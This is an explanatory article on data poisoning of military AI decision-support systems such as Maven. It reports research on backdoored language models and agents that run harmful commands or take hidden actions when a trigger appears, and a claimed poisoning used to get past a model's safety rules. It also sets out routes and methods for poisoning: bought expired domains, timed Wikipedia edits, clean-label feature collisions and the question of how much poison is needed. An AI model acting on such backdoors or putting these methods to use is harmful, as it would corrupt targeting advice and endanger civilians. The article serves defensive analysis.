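# Data poisoning of military decision-support AI, and separating training from deployment to contain it

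## What is an AI decision-support system, and which data shape its output?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data so that an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on them, or a system that retrieves them, behaves as an adversary wants. Armed forces have reason to worry because they now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and compare plans, and much of the data behind these systems comes from places that no military controls. An attacker may be able to poison the data without breaking into anything. Hershkovitz (2026) observes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that it can be enough to leave bad material where a future system will probably collect it.

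An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise a human who makes the military decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its final approach or steering a drone swarm. It lists a wide range of decision-support tasks that governments and vendors have proposed, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, pairing weapons with targets, drafting courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), planning resupply and forecasting political instability.

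### Two systems in service

The main public example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Defense Department. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that by the end of September it become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

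Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven works in more detail, based largely on Palantir's own demonstrations. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures put yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component then proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target.

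Maven also uses large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays a BBC account in which people said that data from Maven went to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and to other language models. The models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

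The language models that do that work changed during 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude's use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. However, the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude for analysis and intelligence work in the week before it confirmed that it had stopped. Both accounts can be true, since Michael said the whole migration was about 90 per cent complete, but they don't establish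 when Maven stopped using Claude. Each change of supplier brings in a model that a different company trained on different data.

GenAI.mil, a portal through which Defense Department staff use commercial language models, is a less clear case of a decision-support system. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that since 31 August 2026 it has offered OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini. The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and over 1.7 million people have logged on since its launch in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Corrupted data matter here too because a logistics plan is still military advice, though a bad answer would lead less directly to a use of force.

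### One request, from sensor to commander

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movements. It then produces a ranked list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians and their surroundings.

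A targeting analyst picks one entry and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence suggests the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position. The new plan relies on a munition with a larger blast radius, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander, with a military lawyer, weighs the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

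By that point the commander is choosing among options that software has already filtered several times. If one of the civilian posts was planted, or the image model has learned to mistake a certain kind of lorry for a launcher, the error enters as one item among thousands. By the time the commander sees it, it is an entry on a list with a confidence level and a strike plan attached.

### Training, weights and inference

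Whether bad data do passing or lasting damage depends on when the model meets them. A model is, at bottom, a very large formula:

y = f(x, w)

Here x is the input, such as an image or a question, and y is the output. The weights, w, are the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of them.

Training sets the weights. A developer shows the model an example, say a photograph with the label "truck", and measures how far the model's output falls from the label. Engineers call that gap the loss, L. An algorithm works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that shrinks it:

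new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

The small number η sets the size of each step. After millions of steps, the model labels most trucks correctly, including trucks that were not in its training data. Language models learn in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label. Training does not check whether labels are true, so if someone has labelled photographs of missile launchers "truck", the same steps move the weights towards the false answer.

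Inference is the use of the model after training. The model computes an output y from an input x, and its weights w stay the same. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called a frozen model. Continuous learning instead updates the weights using operational data, which are the feeds and documents that a deployed system reads as it works. A frozen chatbot can still appear to learn during a conversation because the software around it includes earlier messages in x.

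### Where data enter

Six kinds of data shape what an AI-DSS tells its user.

| Entry point | What enters | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, books, code and public image collections, in bulk | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller, chosen set for a second round of training, such as doctrine or past intelligence reports | The weights |
| Labels | Judgements that people or other models attach to examples: "tank", "hospital", "better answer" | The weights, during training |
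| Retrieval store | Documents and records that the system searches when it answers | The current answer, and any later answer that draws on the same document |
| Live feeds | Imagery, radar tracks, intercepts, new reports | The current answer |
| User feedback | Ratings, corrections, saved conversations | At most the current conversation, unless developers later train on it; then the weights |

A military has the least control over pre-training, because the companies that build general-purpose models do it before any armed force becomes a customer. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so a defence ministry can run one on its own machines and control who has access to it, but the model still retains whatever it learned from its training data.

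Fine-tuning lets the military's own data shape a model's weights. Probasco and colleagues cite the chatbot Donovan, whose maker, Scale AI, advertises that customers can fine-tune it on sensitive or classified government data. The Pentagon plans to go further and let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Classified data are harder for an outsider to reach, but they can still be false, because an agency may have collected them from an enemy who was trying to deceive it.

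Labels should be considered separately from images because the people who write them are often not the people who collect the images. A false label can train a model to make errors even if the image is authentic. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone footage.

A bad document in the retrieval store doesn't change the model's weights, but it can do damage for as long as it stays there. GenAI.mil lets staff upload files and keep them in persistent projects, so one corrupted file could affect many answers. Removing the file ends the problem, except in any reports that people have already copied from those answers. Corruption in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread across many of them.

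User feedback is the hardest entry point to classify from outside. The US Navy's 2026 data strategy describes a cycle in which lessons from operations feed back into "continuous updates to systems, tactics, and training", according to The Decoder's summary. That could mean retraining models on operational data, or only rewriting software and manuals. If developers save today's feeds and conversations for retraining, data that could have distorted only one answer can also alter the model's weights.

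### Poisoning, spoofing and ordinary error

A wrong recommendation can have causes other than poisoning. For example, a system might report a fuel lorry as a missile launcher because an adversary slipped mislabelled pictures into the training data, which made the model's weights faulty. This is poisoning. In a more careful form of it, the backdoor, the error appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The adversary may instead have fitted the lorry with a dummy launch tube. This is spoofing, in which the model works correctly but the evidence is false. The adversary may also have painted the roof with a pattern that a person would ignore but that causes a sound model to misclassify the lorry. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. There may also be no adversary, and the lorry may have been parked at an angle that the training pictures did not cover.

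One way to tell these apart is to ask how a clean model would handle the same scene. If poisoned weights caused the error, a clean model would probably identify the lorry correctly. The dummy launch tube would fool a clean model and quite possibly a human analyst as well. The painted roof might fool a clean model, but an analyst who looked at the photograph would see a lorry. The test is less useful for poison in the retrieval store, because a clean model that reads the same false document may repeat its claim. Fixing that problem requires replacing the document.

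Investigators rarely have an unpoisoned copy of the system to compare against, and ordinary errors are common enough to hide an attack. Models tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that war makes this problem worse because combat data are scarce and the enemy distorts what data exist.

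Records also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, traces the error to a targeting database that still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Maven was processing intelligence for the operation, though the reporting does not establish that AI chose the target. Nobody has suggested that an enemy tampered with the record, but a false entry planted on purpose could lead to the same kind of error.

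The evidence of deliberate corruption comes from laboratory experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed poisoning and related failures in advanced models, and that these could plausibly affect military systems. That inference is reasonable, since the same families of commercial models now run inside Maven.

### Why a human reviewer may miss it

An AI-DSS leaves the decision to a person, and Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This protects against corruption that produces absurd advice, because a commander will notice if the system proposes a strike on his own headquarters. Advice that is wrong but plausible is much harder to catch, and an adversary who poisons a system would presumably aim to produce it.

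Time is part of the difficulty. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the labour spent planning each strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. These figures come from a vendor and exclude any legal and command review that follows planning. Even so, 14 seconds is not long enough to open the original imagery and check the label.

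People also tend to trust automated advice more than they should and to check it less, which psychologists call automation bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be strongest where a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and events move fast. A ranked target list largely fits this description. They add that operators more readily accept output that fits what they already believe. CSET warns that language models can make the problem worse because they may invent a persuasive justification for a wrong answer.

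Corrupted data can also keep a real launcher off the list, which leaves even a diligent reviewer with no entry to question. Checking the list against another source helps only if that source is independent, and Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same reference works and public datasets.

It is much less clear how often any of this defeats a reviewer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe automation bias in military use but do not quantify it, and the Minab reporting offers only one instance. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility, and Sankar has called the claim of over-reliance inaccurate. Palantir has since built tools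 that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools could help with poisoned records as well as outdated ones, provided they have access to a source that has not been corrupted.

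## How do poisoned training data change a model?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on its training examples. An adversary who controls some of those examples can therefore change the weights without direct access to the model, because the developer's own training run makes the change.

### What the adversary wants

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into three groups by their goal. General degradation makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack makes it wrong about cases the adversary has chosen, without affecting its other outputs. A backdoor makes the model behave wrongly when a trigger appears and normally otherwise.

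General degradation would make a model that labels vehicles in aerial photographs confuse tanks, buses and lorries more often. A targeted attack might make it mistake one type of launcher for a fuel lorry while still labelling every other vehicle correctly. A backdoor might make it miss any launcher with a certain pattern of tape on its roof, but spot the same launcher without the tape.

A model that has become worse at everything will probably perform poorly in trials, and the army may then decide not to field it, which could be all the adversary wanted. A targeted attack is harder to notice, but the adversary has to know long in advance which equipment it will want to hide. With a backdoor, the adversary can wait until the day of use to choose what to hide, but someone must then get the trigger in front of the deployed system.

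The groups overlap in practice. Zhao and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which lower accuracy on only one section of the data, such as vehicles photographed in snow. They also describe poisoning that doesn't change accuracy on ordinary inputs but makes the model easier to fool later with adversarial examples. An adversary who planned to fool the model by painting lorry roofs could use such poisoning to make the paint more effective.

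### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives each vehicle a score and labels it military if the score is above a threshold. The classifier sets the threshold midway between the average scores of military and civilian vehicles in its training data. If those averages are 8 and 4, the threshold is 6, and the classifier labels a vehicle that scores 6.2 as military.

Now an adversary adds ten false records to the 90 true civilian ones. Each false record has the label "civilian" and a score of 14.

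new civilian average = (90 × 4 + 10 × 14) / 100 = 5

new threshold = (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5

The vehicle that scores 6.2 now counts as civilian. Nobody has altered that vehicle's score, or the record of any military vehicle.

For this classifier, the size of the shift follows a simple rule:

shift in threshold = ½ × s × (v − 4)

Here s is the false share of the civilian records and v is the score on each false record. The adversary faces a trade-off between them. A routine check for outliers would catch a "civilian" record with a score of 14, which is far above even the military average. False records with a score of 9 would look less strange, but the adversary would need 20 in every 100 civilian records to be false to move the threshold as far. Extra clean data weakens the attack. If the ten false records had joined 900 true ones, the threshold would have moved only to about 6.05, and the vehicle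 with a score of 6.2 would still count as military.

### One decision inside another

Researchers often state poisoning as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation, in which the adversary makes one choice while anticipating another. The lower level belongs to the developer, who picks the weights that give the smallest loss on all the training data:

w* = the weights w that minimise (1 − ε) × L_clean(w) + ε × L_poison(w)

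Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) writes the developer's loss in this form. The developer doesn't see the division and minimises the loss on what looks like one dataset.

The upper level belongs to the adversary:

choose the poisoned data so that G(w*) is as large as possible

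G measures how well the finished model achieves the adversary's goal. If the goal is to degrade the model generally, G can be the model's loss on clean test data. For a targeted attack, G is high when the model gives the chosen wrong answers on the chosen cases. For a backdoor, G needs two parts, one that rewards the wrong behaviour when the trigger is present and one that rewards normal behaviour when it is absent.

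In the threshold example, the developer's level is the rule that puts the threshold midway, and the adversary's goal is any threshold above 6.2. By working backwards from that goal, the adversary could have found that four false records with a score of 14 were enough, since they move the threshold to about 6.21. The other six records only added to the risk of discovery.

Working backwards is much harder with a real network. No formula gives the final weights directly from the data, so in principle the adversary would have to train a new model for every set of poison it wanted to compare. It would also need to know the developer's clean data and the model's design. Zhao and colleagues call attacks that use this knowledge white-box attacks, and treat them as a worst-case benchmark. An adversary that knows less can build a substitute model, craft poison against it and hope that the poison also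 works on the real model.

Many attacks skip the optimisation. BadNets, an early backdoor attack from 2017, only stamped a small pattern on some training images and changed their labels. The recent experiments on language models also generate their poison by fixed procedures. Each experiment therefore shows how much poison worked under one procedure, and a better-optimised attack might need less.

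### False labels, and true labels on altered examples

The simplest poison is a false label on a genuine example. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained image networks on completely random labels. The networks fitted every training example but failed on new pictures, so a network evidently has no built-in way to reject a false label. Zhao and colleagues also report that an adversary does far more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random.

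A reviewer can catch a false label by looking at the picture again. That check fails against clean-label poisoning, in which the adversary alters the example but leaves a label that is still true. One version exploits an image model's features, the list of numbers it computes from each picture and uses to choose a label. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

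An adversary who wants a particular launcher to pass as a lorry can take photographs of real lorries and change the pixels slightly, until their features lie close to the launcher's. The photographs still show lorries and are still labelled "lorry", so a reviewer who opens them sees correctly labelled lorries. During training, the model learns to treat that region of its feature space as lorries. The unaltered launcher falls in the same region, so the model classifies it as a lorry too.

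An adversary can plant a backdoor with either mislabelled or correctly labelled data. NIST, the US standards institute, lists attacks that use correctly labelled ("clean-label") data separately. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, matches its single category of data poisoning to five of NIST's: data poisoning in general, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors. Hiring more people to recheck labels would protect a military against only some of these attacks.

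### Why clean data may not crowd out a backdoor

A training set might contain 10,000 correctly labelled photographs of vehicles and 200 poisoned ones, which show launchers with tape on the roof labelled "lorry". Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both sets. If the model labelled every launcher a lorry, it would fit the poisoned photographs but have large losses on the others. It can fit all 10,200 by labelling a vehicle a lorry whenever it has tape on the roof, because none of the correctly labelled photographs contains tape.

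In the threshold example, each extra clean record pulled the civilian average back towards 4, but adding clean photographs without tape may not weaken what the model learned about tape, because they do not contradict it. Until 2025, most research on poisoned pre-training data nevertheless assumed that an adversary needed to poison a certain percentage of the data. If so, the largest models would be the safest, because they learn from the most text and an adversary would have to poison more of it.

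### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

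The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data would protect a model of a given size. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

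The researchers planted a deliberately harmless behaviour. The model was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets according to Anthropic's account of the work, and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it on a model straight after pre-training. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

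The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Anthropic's charts show that the smallest model nevertheless ended up with the weakest backdoor of the four, so the share of poisoned data was not decisive. With 500 documents, all four models finished close together. It is therefore fair to call the number of documents needed "near-constant", though the term is somewhat loose at 250.

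Souly and colleagues then varied the behaviour and the stage of training. They resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

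These results do not show that 250 documents could skew a military recommendation. The planted effect was gibberish, which a staff officer would notice at once and would not act on. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The researchers also did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

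The number 250 also refers to documents that reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an adversary who posts automated comments would have to target between 100,000 and a million web pages to get that many through. Anthropic similarly argues that access to the data limits attackers more than the number of documents does.

### Harmful actions take more poison

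*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether the result extends to something dangerous. The researchers built agents, which are language models that carry out commands on a computer as well as write text. They poisoned only the pre-training data, aiming to make the agents run a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared, and then gave each model normal further training on clean data.

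When the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, none of the five finished models, which ranged from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, ever ran the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text, or about half a million documents, raised that share to 92.7 per cent for the most effective combination of poison and trigger. On a single attempt, the same models ran the command about half the time.

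This limits what one can conclude from the 250-document study but doesn't cleanly refute it, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Hu and colleagues planted a more complex behaviour and measured it after further training. Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each (calculated from their figures), against an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much poisoned text. The runs with few documents also used only one random seed each, and some of their results are erratic. In one pair of runs, 50,000 documents had less effect than 2,500.

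The attack worked better on larger models. At the same 0.1 per cent share, the success rate of the most effective combination rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Models in commercial use are much larger, though nobody has shown that the trend continues at that size. The kind of trigger also mattered. A string of rare characters set off the 4-billion-parameter model on only 10.5 per cent of prompts. The 92.7 per cent came from ordinary-looking text that could plausibly occur in a victim's own files, and the models also responded to variants of it that were not in the poisoned documents.

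For an AI-DSS, an ordinary trigger would be something like a place name or a unit designation. The adversary would not have to insert it into the system's inputs, because it would appear there in normal use. No experiment cited here has planted a backdoor of that kind in a military system. All of the experiments also used a fixed, easily scored response. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as ranking a real launcher slightly too low and giving a sensible reason for doing so.

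### Count, share and the role of clean data

Whether count or share matters depends partly on the adversary's aim. Halder and colleagues studied general degradation. They trained pairs of language models that were identical except that one of each pair had read poisoned text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share:

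Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The researchers fitted the constants C and a to the results, and both changed with model size and training time. The share of poisoned text matters here, as it did in the threshold example, because clean and poisoned text push the same weights in different directions. The researchers used larger shares than backdoor studies do in order to get a measurable effect.

They also use a simple theory to show why a small share of poisoned data does so little general damage. Near the weights that minimise the loss on clean data, that loss is nearly flat. Poisoning moves the weights by a distance proportional to the poisoned share, ε, so the clean loss rises only in proportion to ε². Cutting the share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. The exponent in their language models was not a whole number, so the real behaviour is more complicated than the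 theory.

Later work on fine-tuning supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden extra action under a chosen condition, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No backdoor met that standard with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

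The clean examples also helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 took the hidden action on no more than 2 per cent of requests where the condition was absent. Only 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit. An adversary who adds too many poisoned examples therefore makes the backdoor easier to notice.

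Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

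The researchers explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael). In the poisoned data both conditions always hold, so the data determine only the sum of a and b. Training methods that favour small weights put most of the effect on a, the weight for the task, so the model doesn't answer in German when Michael asks about something else. The clean lists have the same task but were produced without that tendency, so adding them pushes a towards zero and shifts the effect to b, the weight for the trigger.

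A similar effect appeared with images, which makes the finding relevant to target recognition. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 examples of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. When they put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

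These models are small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In an experiment with archaic bird names, reducing them from 600 to 100 nearly removed the effect. However, one model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones did learn to answer in German. Even so, the result undermines the obvious check of training a model on a suspicious batch of data alone to see whether anything goes wrong.

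A tiny percentage of poisoned data should not reassure a defence ministry, but the number of poisoned documents an attack needs also varies. It took 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish, around 1,000 examples to teach it a hidden action during fine-tuning, and far more to teach it a harmful action that had to survive further training. The stage of training also affects how easily the poison can be found. A thousand false reports would make up a fifth of a military fine-tuning set of 5,000, where a careful reviewer has some chance of noticing them, but they would be practically invisible in a pre-training collection of billions of pages.

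### Why accuracy on clean tests can stay normal

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples that they kept out of training. This accuracy can stay high even when the model has a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one test picture out of 10,000 and the model gets that picture wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, and it doesn't fall at all if no test picture contains the trigger.

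In experiments, poisoned models behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one. The finished models never produced the harmful command on a standard test set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on other tasks without the trigger. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that closely resembled their trigger, and their models still mostly behaved normally. A tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger may therefore see nothing unusual.

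Average accuracy can also fail to reveal targeted poisoning. In the threshold example, only vehicles that score between 6 and 6.5 change label. The model now mislabels military vehicles in that band but correctly labels any civilian vehicles there, so overall accuracy could stay the same or even improve while the adversary's launcher goes unnoticed. Targeted poisoning is easier to miss in large networks because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at the rest.

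General degradation should show up in a clean test because it lowers the score, but the developer needs something to compare the score with. Halder and colleagues could measure small losses because they had trained a matching clean model for every poisoned one. A developer who doesn't suspect poisoning would have no reason to do this, and can't tell from a slightly low score alone whether the cause is sabotage, poor photographs or bad luck in training.

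The training run gives little warning of a backdoor either. In one set of four runs, Pallakonda and colleagues changed only the random seed, and the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. Yet the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in one model and 99.7 per cent in another.

All of this assumes that the test data are clean. If a developer splits a single collection of photographs into training and test sets, false labels will end up in both, and the poisoned model will score well for repeating them.

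## How could an adversary reach a military system's training data, and has it happened?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers poisoned the training data themselves. A real adversary has to get poison into data that somebody else collects, and military data may pass through a web crawler, a labelling firm or an ally before it is used for training.

| Route | What the adversary needs | Who controls the data |
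|---|---|---|
| Public web text and images | A website, an account on someone else's site, or an expired domain name | Site owners, then the companies that crawl the web |
| Open datasets and downloadable models | A way to alter a dataset, or to publish a model that others adopt | The university, company or volunteers who maintain it |
| Labelling contractors | A job with the contractor, or influence over someone who has one | The contractor, under the customer's instructions |
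| Insiders | Authorised access to data, filters or training code | The developer or the armed force |
| Data shared by allies | Access to the ally's sources or systems | The ally, until it hands the data over |
| The physical scene | Control over what stands in front of the sensor | The military controls the images, but the adversary controls what they show |

### Buying a place in a public dataset

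Most early research on poisoning assumed that the adversary could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could do so, and found two weaknesses in how people distributed large web datasets at the time.

One attack is called split-view poisoning. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures, was distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer who wanted the dataset had to download the pictures from those addresses. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset afterward trains on a picture that its maintainers never saw, with a caption written for the original.

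At 2023 prices, US$60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of the dataset. They could not change the captions, so they replaced pictures whose captions already contained the wrong answer they wanted. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, logged the requests and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

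The other weakness, which they called frontrunning, comes from the periodic snapshots that developers use to train on Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when it was copied. The English snapshots began on fixed dates and copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An adversary could make a false edit just beforehand, and it would stay in the snapshot after volunteers had removed it from the page.

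Carlini and colleagues estimated that an adversary could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles in this way. The figure was higher for most of the other languages they studied, reaching 25.3 per cent in one. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these shares. The difference between languages still matters to armed forces, which want models that can read both their own language and an adversary's.

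After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten image datasets they studied began publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until trusted moderators had corrected it.

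Hashes stop split-view poisoning, but they also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, largely because websites resize and recompress pictures. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the paper first appeared. A matching hash shows only that the picture is the one the maintainers saw, so hashes can't detect poisoning that happened before then.

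### Models, labels and insiders

A military that adds its own mission data to an open dataset still depends on the open data. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, warns that manipulation of open data can be hard to detect and can compromise the deployed system. A downloadable model carries the same risks, and it often comes without the data used to train it.

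The one claimed case of this kind involves DeepSeek R1, a downloadable Chinese language model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The model then learned from that text, and users could exploit what it had learned to get past its safety rules. However, Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, so the evidence comes from the person who claims to have carried out the attack.

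A labelling contractor's staff are well placed to supply false labels. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber techniques funded by the US National Security Agency, describes how an adversary might flip labels or corrupt the reference data that developers treat as the truth. Corrupted reference data would also spoil any test that relied on them. The entry, which concerns space systems, also lists simulated scenes as a target. Armed forces have few real images of combat, so they have reason to use simulated ones, and whoever builds the simulation decides what a launcher looks like in it. The entry does not report an actual incident.

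Inside access can help an adversary poison training data even without permission to change that data. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company and use them to study how the company filters its data. They then fill public code repositories with poison designed to pass the filter, and the company collects it during its normal data collection. The company's access logs might reveal the use of stolen credentials, but they would contain no record of tampering with the training set.

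Data from an ally carry that ally's weaknesses. In its 2022 strategy for network security, quoted by the National Academies, the Pentagon concedes that its data are often "not fully vetted or secured from the point of origin to use". An ally that receives such data is less able to check them than the Pentagon is. Intelligence services also tend to conceal their sources to protect them, so the recipient may never learn who first collected an image or a report.

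### Staging the scene

An adversary can poison training data without breaking into a computer if it controls what the other side photographs. The National Academies list camouflage, concealment and deception as possible ways to corrupt training data and labels even when cyber defences hold.

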